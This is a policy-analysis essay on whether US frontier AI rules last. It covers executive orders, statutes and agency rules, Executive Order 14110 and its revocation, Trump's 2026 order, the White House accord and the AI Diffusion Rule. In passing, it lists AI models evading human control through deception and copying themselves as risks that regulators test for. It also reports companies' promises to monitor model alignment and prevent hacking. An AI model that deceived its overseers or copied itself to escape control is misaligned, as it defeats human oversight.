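Random reversals don't improve an uncertain rule, and they harm one that was probably right. But reversals can be useful even if they follow the evidence only loosely. In the last two rows, an easily reversed rule does better than a nearly permanent one when nobody knows whether the rule is any good, and worse when people have good reason to trust it. Gersen similarly concludes that making a law hard to change may be ideal when the first decision is likely to be correct. On this reasoning, a basic duty to report test results should be durable, since few people think it is a mistake, while a computation threshold should be easy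 to change.

Commerce's reporting proposal supports the objection, because it did not survive a change of president even though the burden was light and the companies accepted the principle. Conservative critics had objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. That is a reason to find another legal basis, but it doesn't show that the reports were useless.

Other reversals have happened without an election. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the Trump administration's June 2026 order on voluntary testing as a sharp change of course within a single presidency. New information about what models can do may prompt such a change, but so may public worry.

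The objection is stronger against executive orders than against final agency rules, because courts review an agency's reasons for repealing a rule. Commerce had only proposed its reporting rule, so it could drop the proposal without facing that review.

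## The case that political support matters more than legal form

Both of these arguments depend on the assumption that a rule's legal form largely decides how long it lasts. Some political scientists and legal scholars put more weight on politics and think a measure lasts when organized groups benefit from it and would fight to keep it, whether it came from Congress or a president.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 shows that a statute can be short-lived when the people it was meant to help don't defend it. It gave older Americans more insurance against very large medical bills and charged them for it, with better-off retirees paying the most. Many of them were furious, and Congress repealed the law the year after President Reagan signed it. According to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*, the vote was historic because entitlement programs are among the hardest to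 repeal.

### How a rule gains defenders

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major reforms after Congress enacted them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but later Congresses put many breaks back. Each break had a lobby behind it, while the benefits of a simpler tax code were spread thinly over all taxpayers. Airline deregulation in 1978 lasted much better. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new discount carriers appeared, and soon few companies wanted to return to government-set fares and routes.

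Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish two ways to entrench a policy, or make it hard to reverse. Formal entrenchment works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, such as a requirement for a two-thirds vote. Functional entrenchment works through the policy's effects, when it strengthens the allies of the politicians who enacted it or weakens their opponents. For example, a law that helps unions to organize strengthens groups that will later campaign against its repeal. Courts have policed formal entrenchment and mostly ignored the functional kind, and Levinson and Sachs question whether that makes sense when the two can have the same effect.

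A frontier AI rule could gain defenders in a similar way. If a rule required an outside audit of every large developer each year, within a few years some audit firms would depend on it for income and have a strong reason to lobby against repeal. The developers' compliance staff would depend on it for their jobs. A developer that had already paid for secure test systems could not recover that money after a repeal, while newer rivals would avoid the expense. It might therefore defend a rule that it opposed at first.

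Different measures would create very different sets of defenders.

| Measure | Who would lose if it ended | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to send existing test results to an agency | Officials who use the results | Developers, slightly |
| Annual outside audits | Audit firms, and developers that have already paid to comply | Developers that have not |
| Licenses for chip exports | American AI developers with Chinese rivals | Nvidia, AMD and their foreign customers |
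| Ban on new state AI rules | Developers that operate nationally | States and advocacy groups that want stricter rules |

The reporting duty is the least objectionable measure, but it has the weakest defenders. Nobody's income depended on the Commerce Department's reporting proposal when the department abandoned it in 2025. The ban on state rules has the strongest defenders because the companies it protects are few, rich and well organized. The public would benefit most from safety rules, but most people would not notice if one disappeared.

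Rules also provoke backlash, the subject of Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023). Chip export controls reduce Nvidia's sales as long as they remain strict, so the company has a reason to keep lobbying against them.

Political support also depends partly on legal form, because if a rule seems unlikely to last, no one will start an audit firm, and the rule will never gain the defenders that could save it. A statute would help, but so might an executive order if the government paid for the first few years of audits, because the firms would then exist by the time a new president took office.

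People who want rules to be easy to correct should worry about entrenchment, because audit firms would defend a useless audit as hard as a useful one. Similarly, in a formal model by the economists Coate and Morris (1999), a company may pay a politician to preserve a policy that benefits its industry because moving to another industry would be expensive, and the policy can survive even though voters would be better off without it.

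### Weak groups get orders and strong groups get statutes

Executive orders may also be short-lived because of who asks for them. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* (2024) that a group strong enough to get a law through Congress is usually strong enough to protect it later. A weaker group has to settle for action by a friendly president, and it is often still weak when an unfriendly one takes office. On this account, statutes would outlast orders even if both were equally easy to repeal.

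Foster sets this out in a model where policy is a point on a line and policy starts at 0. One group wants to move it left, a rival wants to move it right, and each spends money to shift what politicians prefer. Congress initially prefers 1. The president agrees with the left-leaning group but can move policy alone only as far as −0.5, because existing law limits the president's discretion.

In Foster's illustrative example, the rival has 2 units to spend, which pushes Congress from 1 to 3. The left-leaning group therefore needs more than 3.5 units to make Congress want a policy further left than −0.5. It gets a statute if it has that much money and an order if it has less.

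Suppose the group has 2 units, so the president issues an order that moves policy to −0.5. A new president and Congress then take office, and both prefer 1. The two groups' equal spending cancels out, so the new government undoes the order. The order survives only if the group's gain from it and its rival's loss total at least 1.5 units. A group that started with more than 3.5 units would not need this help, because the same spending that won the statute would stop the next Congress from repealing it.

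Foster does not deny that statutes are harder to repeal for legal reasons. But those reasons can't explain why some orders survive a hostile successor, and he cites federal cannabis policy as a case where an order changed the balance of political support. In 2009 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to prioritize people who sold or used cannabis for medical purposes, which federal law still prohibited. After Colorado and Washington State legalized recreational use in 2012, another memo left most enforcement to the states. Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded both memos in January 2018, but by then the legal industry provided jobs and tax revenue and had lobbyists. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican who had not favored legalization in 2012, held up 20 Justice Department nominations for three months until the administration promised to leave his state's industry alone. Two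 years after Sessions acted, there was no clear sign that federal enforcement had resumed.

The cannabis case is less encouraging for AI safety rules than it first looks. The industry defended the memos because they lifted a burden from it, whereas most safety rules add a burden. The memos also told prosecutors to do less, so a later administration could continue the policy by doing nothing. A testing or audit rule needs officials to keep checking compliance, so a hostile administration could let it lapse without a public fight.

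Another of Foster's examples, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, is closer. The Obama administration created the program in 2012, and it protects from deportation some immigrants brought to the country as children. The Trump administration tried to end it, but the Supreme Court blocked the attempt in 2020, partly because officials had not properly considered how much the immigrants, their families and their employers had come to rely on it. An AI audit firm could make a similar argument in court, though a developer would have much less reason to sue to keep the rules that apply to it.

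Some policies never build this kind of support. Since 1985, Republican presidents have barred foreign organizations that provide or promote abortions from receiving federal money, and Democratic presidents have lifted the ban. Foster thinks the policy keeps changing because neither version does much to strengthen or weaken the groups that care about it.

He also sees a problem for democracy when an order outlasts a president who opposes it. That may be fine if the public has tried the policy and come to like it, but it is more worrying if an interest group has used money it made from the policy to get around public opinion.

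### How long executive orders survive

If political support decides how long measures last, they should be most at risk when their opponents take power. Researchers have tested this with survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order or a law will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how that risk changes with circumstances such as a new president.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She found that an order's chances of surviving depended on how closely the current president agreed with the one who issued it, and on how strong its basis in statute was. The finding about statute supports people who stress legal form. She also found that orders issued under divided government, when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress, were less likely to be revoked. She thinks presidents write more moderate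 orders when Congress is hostile, which gives their successors less to object to. Foster suggests that presidents facing a hostile Congress may also choose policies that are likely to build support over time.

*Between Two Fires*, another study of executive orders, found that presidents later altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted in more than one group. But incoming presidents are selective. In their first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Presidents also altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them.

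In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky checked Thrower's data and extended it to 2021, for a total of roughly 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations. They found errors, including 65 orders matched with the wrong revoking president. They also found that a single 1986 Reagan order accounted for about 23% of the revocations in the original data. It canceled more than 360 orders, the vast majority of which had already served their purpose. Correcting the errors did not change the main results much, but adding or removing other variables could shrink or even reverse an estimated effect. The most robust result was that presidents tend to revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with. It is much less certain that orders issued under divided government last longer.

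One explanation for why some orders last is that their effects are hard to undo, because the orders sell land, move an embassy or release secret documents. This has little to do with interest groups or legal form. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled some kinds of military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the government had already destroyed much of the equipment, and the revocation had no practical effect on what police received. Published safety test results for AI models would be similar, since no later president could make them secret again.

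### How long laws and programs survive

Statutes are also less permanent than their reputation suggests. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the three found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. The rates rose when party control of Congress changed, and eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. Discussing the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said that a program had a 4 to 5% chance of dying or changing into something else in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs would do so within a decade.

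Agencies face a similar early risk. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) covers federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and finds that the risk of termination was highest about five years after creation. The risk was lower under divided government and, surprisingly, when deficits were high. Five years is longer than a presidential term, so an agency created early in one term would face its highest risk in the next, under either the same president or a new one.

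Legal form does seem to matter for agencies. The political scientist David Lewis found that agencies with a basis in statute and some insulation from political control survived longer than others. This is probably the best evidence in these studies for writing an AI testing office into law, but it is weaker if the agencies that Congress wrote into law already had more supporters, as one would expect from Foster's argument.

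Outright repeal of a major law is much less common. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead count 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about one every 18 months. Repeals came in bursts, when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans had after the 1994 elections. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), they also found, using survival analysis, that a law was more likely to be repealed once voters had replaced the coalition that passed it, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically.

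Congress can also change what a law does without repealing it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines why Congress strengthens or weakens some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others unchanged. Maltzman and Shipan argue that conditions at the time of enactment affect a law's stability, including divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. They also expect Congress to revisit complex laws, whose effects are uncertain, and laws that were divisive when they passed. A frontier AI law would almost certainly be complex. Whether it would be divisive depends on who writes it, so Obernolte and Trahan may be right that only a law written by both parties would last.

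The Affordable Care Act of 2010 shows that a law can survive while losing important parts. Congress passed it without any Republican votes, and it has survived repeated attempts at repeal. But Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress or the courts have since repealed or scaled back several of its most important provisions, some of which never took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress postponed twice and then repealed in 2019 before anyone had paid it. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass can make it easier to dismantle later. An AI law with a distant start date would carry this risk, because companies would have years to lobby against it before any auditor was earning money from it and had a reason to defend it.

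### Applying the counts to frontier AI

These studies support the modest claim that laws and orders are most vulnerable when their opponents take power, and that a statute does not remove that danger. But they measure who holds office much better than they measure which groups support a policy and how strong those groups are, so they can't establish that political support matters more than legal form. The findings on statutory authority and on agencies suggest that form matters too.

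The policies in these counts also differ from frontier AI rules in that few of them regulate a new technology. Many executive orders deal with routine matters such as federal pay or public land management, and many programs give money or services to people who would notice if they stopped. A frontier AI rule would restrict a handful of very rich companies for the benefit of a public that may never see the harm it prevented. The 1986 tax reform is a better comparison than Social Security, and it eroded even though it was a statute.

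Most of the counts also record only what happened to a document. The Justice Department's cannabis memos would be recorded as revoked, although the policy they created continued, and Obama's Guantánamo order would be recorded as surviving his presidency, although it was never carried out.

The studies also use different measures. One counts revoked orders, another counts programs that died or changed, and a third counts only major repeals. Because the periods and events differ, comparing the 31% of orders that presidents revoked with the 4 to 5% annual risk for young programs cannot show that either instrument is safer.

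The largest obstacle to comparing orders with statutes is that politicians do not choose between them at random. If strong groups get statutes and weak ones get orders, as Foster argues, a simple comparison exaggerates how much durability comes from the statute itself. But presidents use orders for small matters that no successor would bother to cancel, which makes orders look more durable than they would be for a controversial subject like AI. Nobody has measured how far these two biases offset each other.

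## Executive orders: what survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110

Studies of revoked orders record one event for each order, but a large order starts many projects, which can end at different times. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the duty the order had placed on AI developers, but federal agencies continued other work the order had started, some of it under a new name. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the government another way to examine new models before release.

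### What developers had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. The order defined these as broadly capable models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

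Developers had to report any training that was planned or under way and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting duty gave officials no power to stop a model's release.

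Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order set these interim thresholds, which the commerce secretary could replace and was supposed to update regularly:

| What the duty covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
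| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster that just met the third threshold would need a million seconds, about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs are slower, so the threshold applied to facilities that could train a covered model within weeks or a few months.

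Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold for general models. The reporting duty therefore mostly informed the government about companies' plans for the next generation of models. By similar estimates, the first models above the threshold came out in early 2025, at about the time the duty ended.

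Biden used Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require the reports. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but the possibility of prison might worry an executive.

The order used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to reach foreign developers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who used their computers to train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce proposed such rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office.

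### The rule that Commerce did not finish

The Commerce Department started with a pilot survey of companies in early 2024. On 11 September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys of defense industries, proposed to make this reporting routine. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added the reporting requirements to the bureau's existing regulations on industrial surveys.

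The proposal would have required developers and owners of large clusters to notify the bureau every quarter of their plans for the next six months, and then to answer its questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, a small example of an agency adjusting a technical threshold without asking Congress.

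Commerce ran out of time to finalize the rule. It published the proposal more than ten months after Biden's order and four months before his term ended. In mid-November, after Trump had won the election, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal.

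A final rule would have been harder to drop than a proposed one. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* says the proposal rested on both the order and the Defense Production Act, so revoking the order would probably not have canceled the rule, though Congress might have canceled it under the Congressional Review Act. Even if the rule had stayed in force, Trump's officials could have left the quarterly reports unread and sent companies no questions.

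### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Official accounts differ on which of the two revoked Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the first, which is almost certainly right because Executive Order 14179 refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Trump named the second in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

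Executive Order 14148 canceled Biden's instructions, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under them. In Executive Order 14179, Trump therefore told his science, AI and national security advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed. Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

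Officials therefore had to decide what to do with each surviving piece of work. The main pieces ended up as follows.

| Part of the 2023 program | What happened to it | Does a separate statute explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report training, tests and clusters | Ended at once | No. The Defense Production Act allowed the duty but did not require it |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Lapsed | No. No statute required Commerce to finish it |
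| OMB memoranda on agencies' use of AI | Replaced | Largely. Congress had required guidance of this kind |
| AI Safety Institute | Survived with a new name and mission | Only partly. NIST had the power to run it but no duty to |
| Finished NIST documents | Survived | Partly. Congress had asked for the framework they supplement |

### Why the reporting duty ended

The reporting duty ended because Trump no longer wanted it, and no other law required Commerce to continue. Commerce kept its power to collect information, though, because a 2012 order by President Obama had already delegated the survey power in the Defense Production Act to the commerce secretary, and that order remained in force.

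The Commerce Department still uses its Defense Production Act power to collect information from companies. In November 2026 the Pentagon and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 organizations on barriers to industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey under the Act. The government could have asked a handful of AI developers for reports in the same way.

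The duty also ended before NIST had finished the most important part, the guidelines on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. Biden's order had asked for these guidelines, which would have supported the red-team reports. NIST published a second draft of its main document on the misuse of these models in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, but had not issued a final version.

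### How the safety institute survived

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed his order, and put it inside NIST. The institute took on much of the testing and guidance that the order had assigned to NIST. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

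In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The center was to focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. But it kept testing American models. In September 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI described their continuing work with the center, and OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

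Statute only partly explains why NIST's AI institute survived the revocation. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gives NIST a role in developing standards and measurements for trustworthy AI. That made the institute's work lawful before and after the revocation, but it did not require NIST to keep the institute. A 2024 Senate bill on voluntary AI standards, evaluation tools and testbeds would have written the institute into law. A committee approved the bill, but Congress never passed it.

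The institute probably lasted because it was useful to the new administration and burdened companies little. Its agreements placed no duty on anyone who had not signed, so developers had no reason to lobby for its closure. Trump's officials also wanted to know whether models could help with cyberattacks, and in particular how Chinese models compared with American ones. This fits the argument that a measure survives when people in power find it valuable. But the officials kept the parts they valued and dropped others, so a program can survive without its original purpose.

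The same agreements offer a little evidence on whether companies invest less in testing when they expect a duty to end. Anthropic and OpenAI kept cooperating after reporting stopped being compulsory, which counts somewhat against the view that only a lasting legal duty will keep companies testing. But both had volunteered in the first place, and no public figures show whether other developers cut their testing staff after the election.

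### The documents that nobody had to obey

By July 2024, NIST had finished some of its work under Executive Order 14110, including guides to the risks of generative AI and to secure software development for generative models. The guides supplement two older, broader NIST frameworks, and companies can choose whether to follow them. NIST did not withdraw them when Trump revoked the order. Because they imposed no duties to enforce, leaving them in place required almost nothing of the administration.

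Congress had also called for the AI Risk Management Framework in the 2020 Act, and NIST had published it nine months before Biden's order. The framework therefore had a firmer basis than the later guides, but Congress had left its contents to NIST, and Trump's officials used that freedom. In July 2025 they published America's AI Action Plan, which Executive Order 14179 had called for, and recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, so the administration was also using NIST and other agencies to carry out a large program of its own.

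The two OMB memoranda had more practical force, though only over federal agencies. The first, from March 2024, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of how they used AI, and apply minimum safeguards to uses that affected people's rights or safety. The second, from September 2024, covered how agencies buy AI. OMB replaced both on 3 April 2025, about ten days after Trump's 60-day deadline.

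The 2025 memoranda put more weight on adopting AI quickly and buying American products, but they kept much of the 2024 procedure. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers and AI inventories, and to test certain systems and assess their effects before using them. OMB merged Biden's two categories of risky uses into a single category of "high-impact" AI.

Separate statutes probably explain what survived of the order's provisions on federal agencies' use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on that use and to keep updating it for ten years, and a 2022 law required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Trump could change the guidance but could not lawfully do away with it.

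OMB missed the statute's September 2021 deadline by about two and a half years. It issued the guidance on 28 March 2024, the day the 150 days allowed by Biden's order ran out. The order got the guidance written, and the statute made it harder for the next president to abandon it altogether.

### The Defense Production Act's expiry date

The reporting duty would have faced a second risk even if Trump had left Biden's order alone, because most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that do not expire, and Section 705, which supported the reports, is not among them.

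Congress missed the deadline, and most of the government's powers under the Defense Production Act expired, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes. Congress revived them about six weeks later, in November 2025, in the law that ended a government shutdown. During the lapse, Commerce probably could not have compelled an AI developer to send a new report. A quarterly reporting rule might have lost one round of reports at most, but a longer lapse would have done more damage. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

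Congress has kept the Act going with short extensions since it lapsed in 2025. The first ran to 30 January 2026, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service note, and a defense law passed in December 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. In early September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap funding law that also extended defense production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. This extension probably runs to 11 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* gives that end date for the law's funding and for another expiring power, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) used it in neighboring sections of its draft.

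At the start of December, the power behind the 2023 duty is due to expire within days unless Congress renews it again. A permanent lapse looks unlikely. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer-term revision of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In October the administration also announced plans to use the Act to raise gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecasts that Congress will deal with the year's expiring programs either in a large package or through another temporary extension into early 2027.

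Each short renewal of the Defense Production Act gives Congress a chance to forbid or explicitly endorse its use for frontier AI reporting. Because the Act could lapse at the next deadline, a president who relies on it cannot promise companies or auditors that the reporting duty will last beyond that date. An order based on a permanent statute, such as the Export Control Reform Act, would not have this weakness.

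### Trump's own order on frontier models

By spring 2026 the Trump administration was again seeking early access to new models, mainly because officials worried about AI systems that could find and exploit software flaws. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but canceled the event, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes a consultant who attributes the delay to pressure from industry, including from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut that period to a maximum of 30 days.

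Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified way to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. The partners would include companies that run critical infrastructure, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers use the model to find them.

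Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The government kept its other powers, and ten days later Anthropic shut off its newest models under an export control directive. A developer deciding in the summer of 2026 whether to volunteer for the framework would have known that officials could also act without its consent.

Trump's order and Biden's both aim to give the government early sight of powerful models, and PPC Land argues that they therefore follow the same logic. However, the 2023 duty made companies send reports, including results from their own tests, without giving officials the models themselves. Officials got that access through the institute's voluntary agreements of August 2024, which Trump's order resembles much more closely. The 2026 framework lets the government examine more than the 2023 duty did,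 but developers can refuse.

The order also shifted leadership of the work from Commerce and NIST, which are now consulted, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order, such as whether AI systems reflect human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the order provided no new money and did not define "covered frontier model".

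Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organizations, urged Trump to publish it. Some secrecy makes sense, since a public list of the capabilities that make a model count as dangerous could help attackers. But while the terms stay secret, outsiders cannot judge whether developers are taking part or whether the tests are any good. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* records that Senator Sanders objected to the whole approach, saying the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

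### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The companies promised four layers of protection. First, each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and in use, watching for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will make sure that its models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team will check that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the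 problems are fixed.

These promises include an outside audit and a board committee, which Biden's 2023 order did not require. A developer could also have met that order's reporting duty without hiring an independent evaluator. But the accord lets each company choose its own evaluator. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

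| | 2023 reporting duty | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those with advanced cyber abilities, as judged by the National Security Agency | Frontier models of the companies that signed |
| What the company does | Reports on training, security and its test results | Gives the government access for up to 30 days | Monitors its models, hires an outside evaluator and sets up a board committee |
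| Who learns the results | Commerce Department | Federal agencies | The company and its board |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine or prison | None | None |

The differences in coverage matter as much as the change from compulsory to voluntary. A classified test of cyber ability can keep up with more efficient training, unlike a fixed computing threshold. But Trump's framework would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking and could help someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 duty covered such models if their training used enough computation, and set a much lower threshold for those trained on biological data. The companies promised under the accord to watch for biological risks, but nothing in its four layers requires them to tell the government what they find.

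The 2023 duty would also have been more useful for spotting a developer that did little testing, because a company with no results to report would have stood out to officials receiving its rivals' reports. Under the two voluntary arrangements, a careless developer can stay out of the framework, decline to sign the accord, or sign and hire an undemanding evaluator.

Both of Trump's measures are easy to end, but the companies that signed the accord acknowledged a more permanent option. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they said that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress could do so by making outside audits compulsory, and the companies would find it awkward to oppose a duty they had publicly accepted. They could still fight over who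 chooses the auditor and whether the government sees the results, the two questions the accord leaves to them.

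## Agency rules: how the AI Diffusion Rule was undone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finished its reporting rule for AI developers, but in the last week of Biden's presidency it issued a binding rule on AI chips. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. Although a binding agency rule is in theory much harder to undo than an executive order, the Trump administration stopped this one with a press release before anyone had to comply with it.

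### What the rule required

Exporters already needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Chinese companies could get around this by buying chips through intermediaries elsewhere or by renting time on chips in foreign data centers. BIS responded by extending the license requirement to most of the world and dividing countries into three groups.

| Country group | Licenses for advanced chips |
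|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Buyers based there generally needed none |
| Most other countries, such as India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Needed for orders above about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year. BIS would normally approve them until the country reached its limit of about 50,000 |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Needed for any quantity, and BIS would normally refuse |

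The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. The chip counts come from *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS set the limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000. According to LexBlog, each country in the middle group could have up to 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 through 2027, or about 49,000 H100s. A country's limit could double if its government promised to protect the chips.

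Companies that run data centers could also apply for approval to build in many countries without a license for each shipment. An American company with this approval had to keep at least 50% of its controlled chips in the United States, at least 75% in the United States and allied countries combined, and no more than 7% in any other single country. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes these terms and a new control on AI models themselves.

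The AI Diffusion Rule imposed the first American export control on the weights of frontier models. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting duty, but only if the developer kept the weights private. Companies based in the United States or allied countries could still move their weights almost anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS also exempted any private model that was less capable than the best open model, so the control would have narrowed as open models improved, without an amendment.

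Some specialists doubted that BIS could enforce all this. CSIS analysts pointed out that the agency would rely heavily on buyers to report how many chips they already had. It would also need an up-to-date count for every country with a limit, and would have to choose between companies when several applied for the last of a country's allowance.

### From the press release to the repeal

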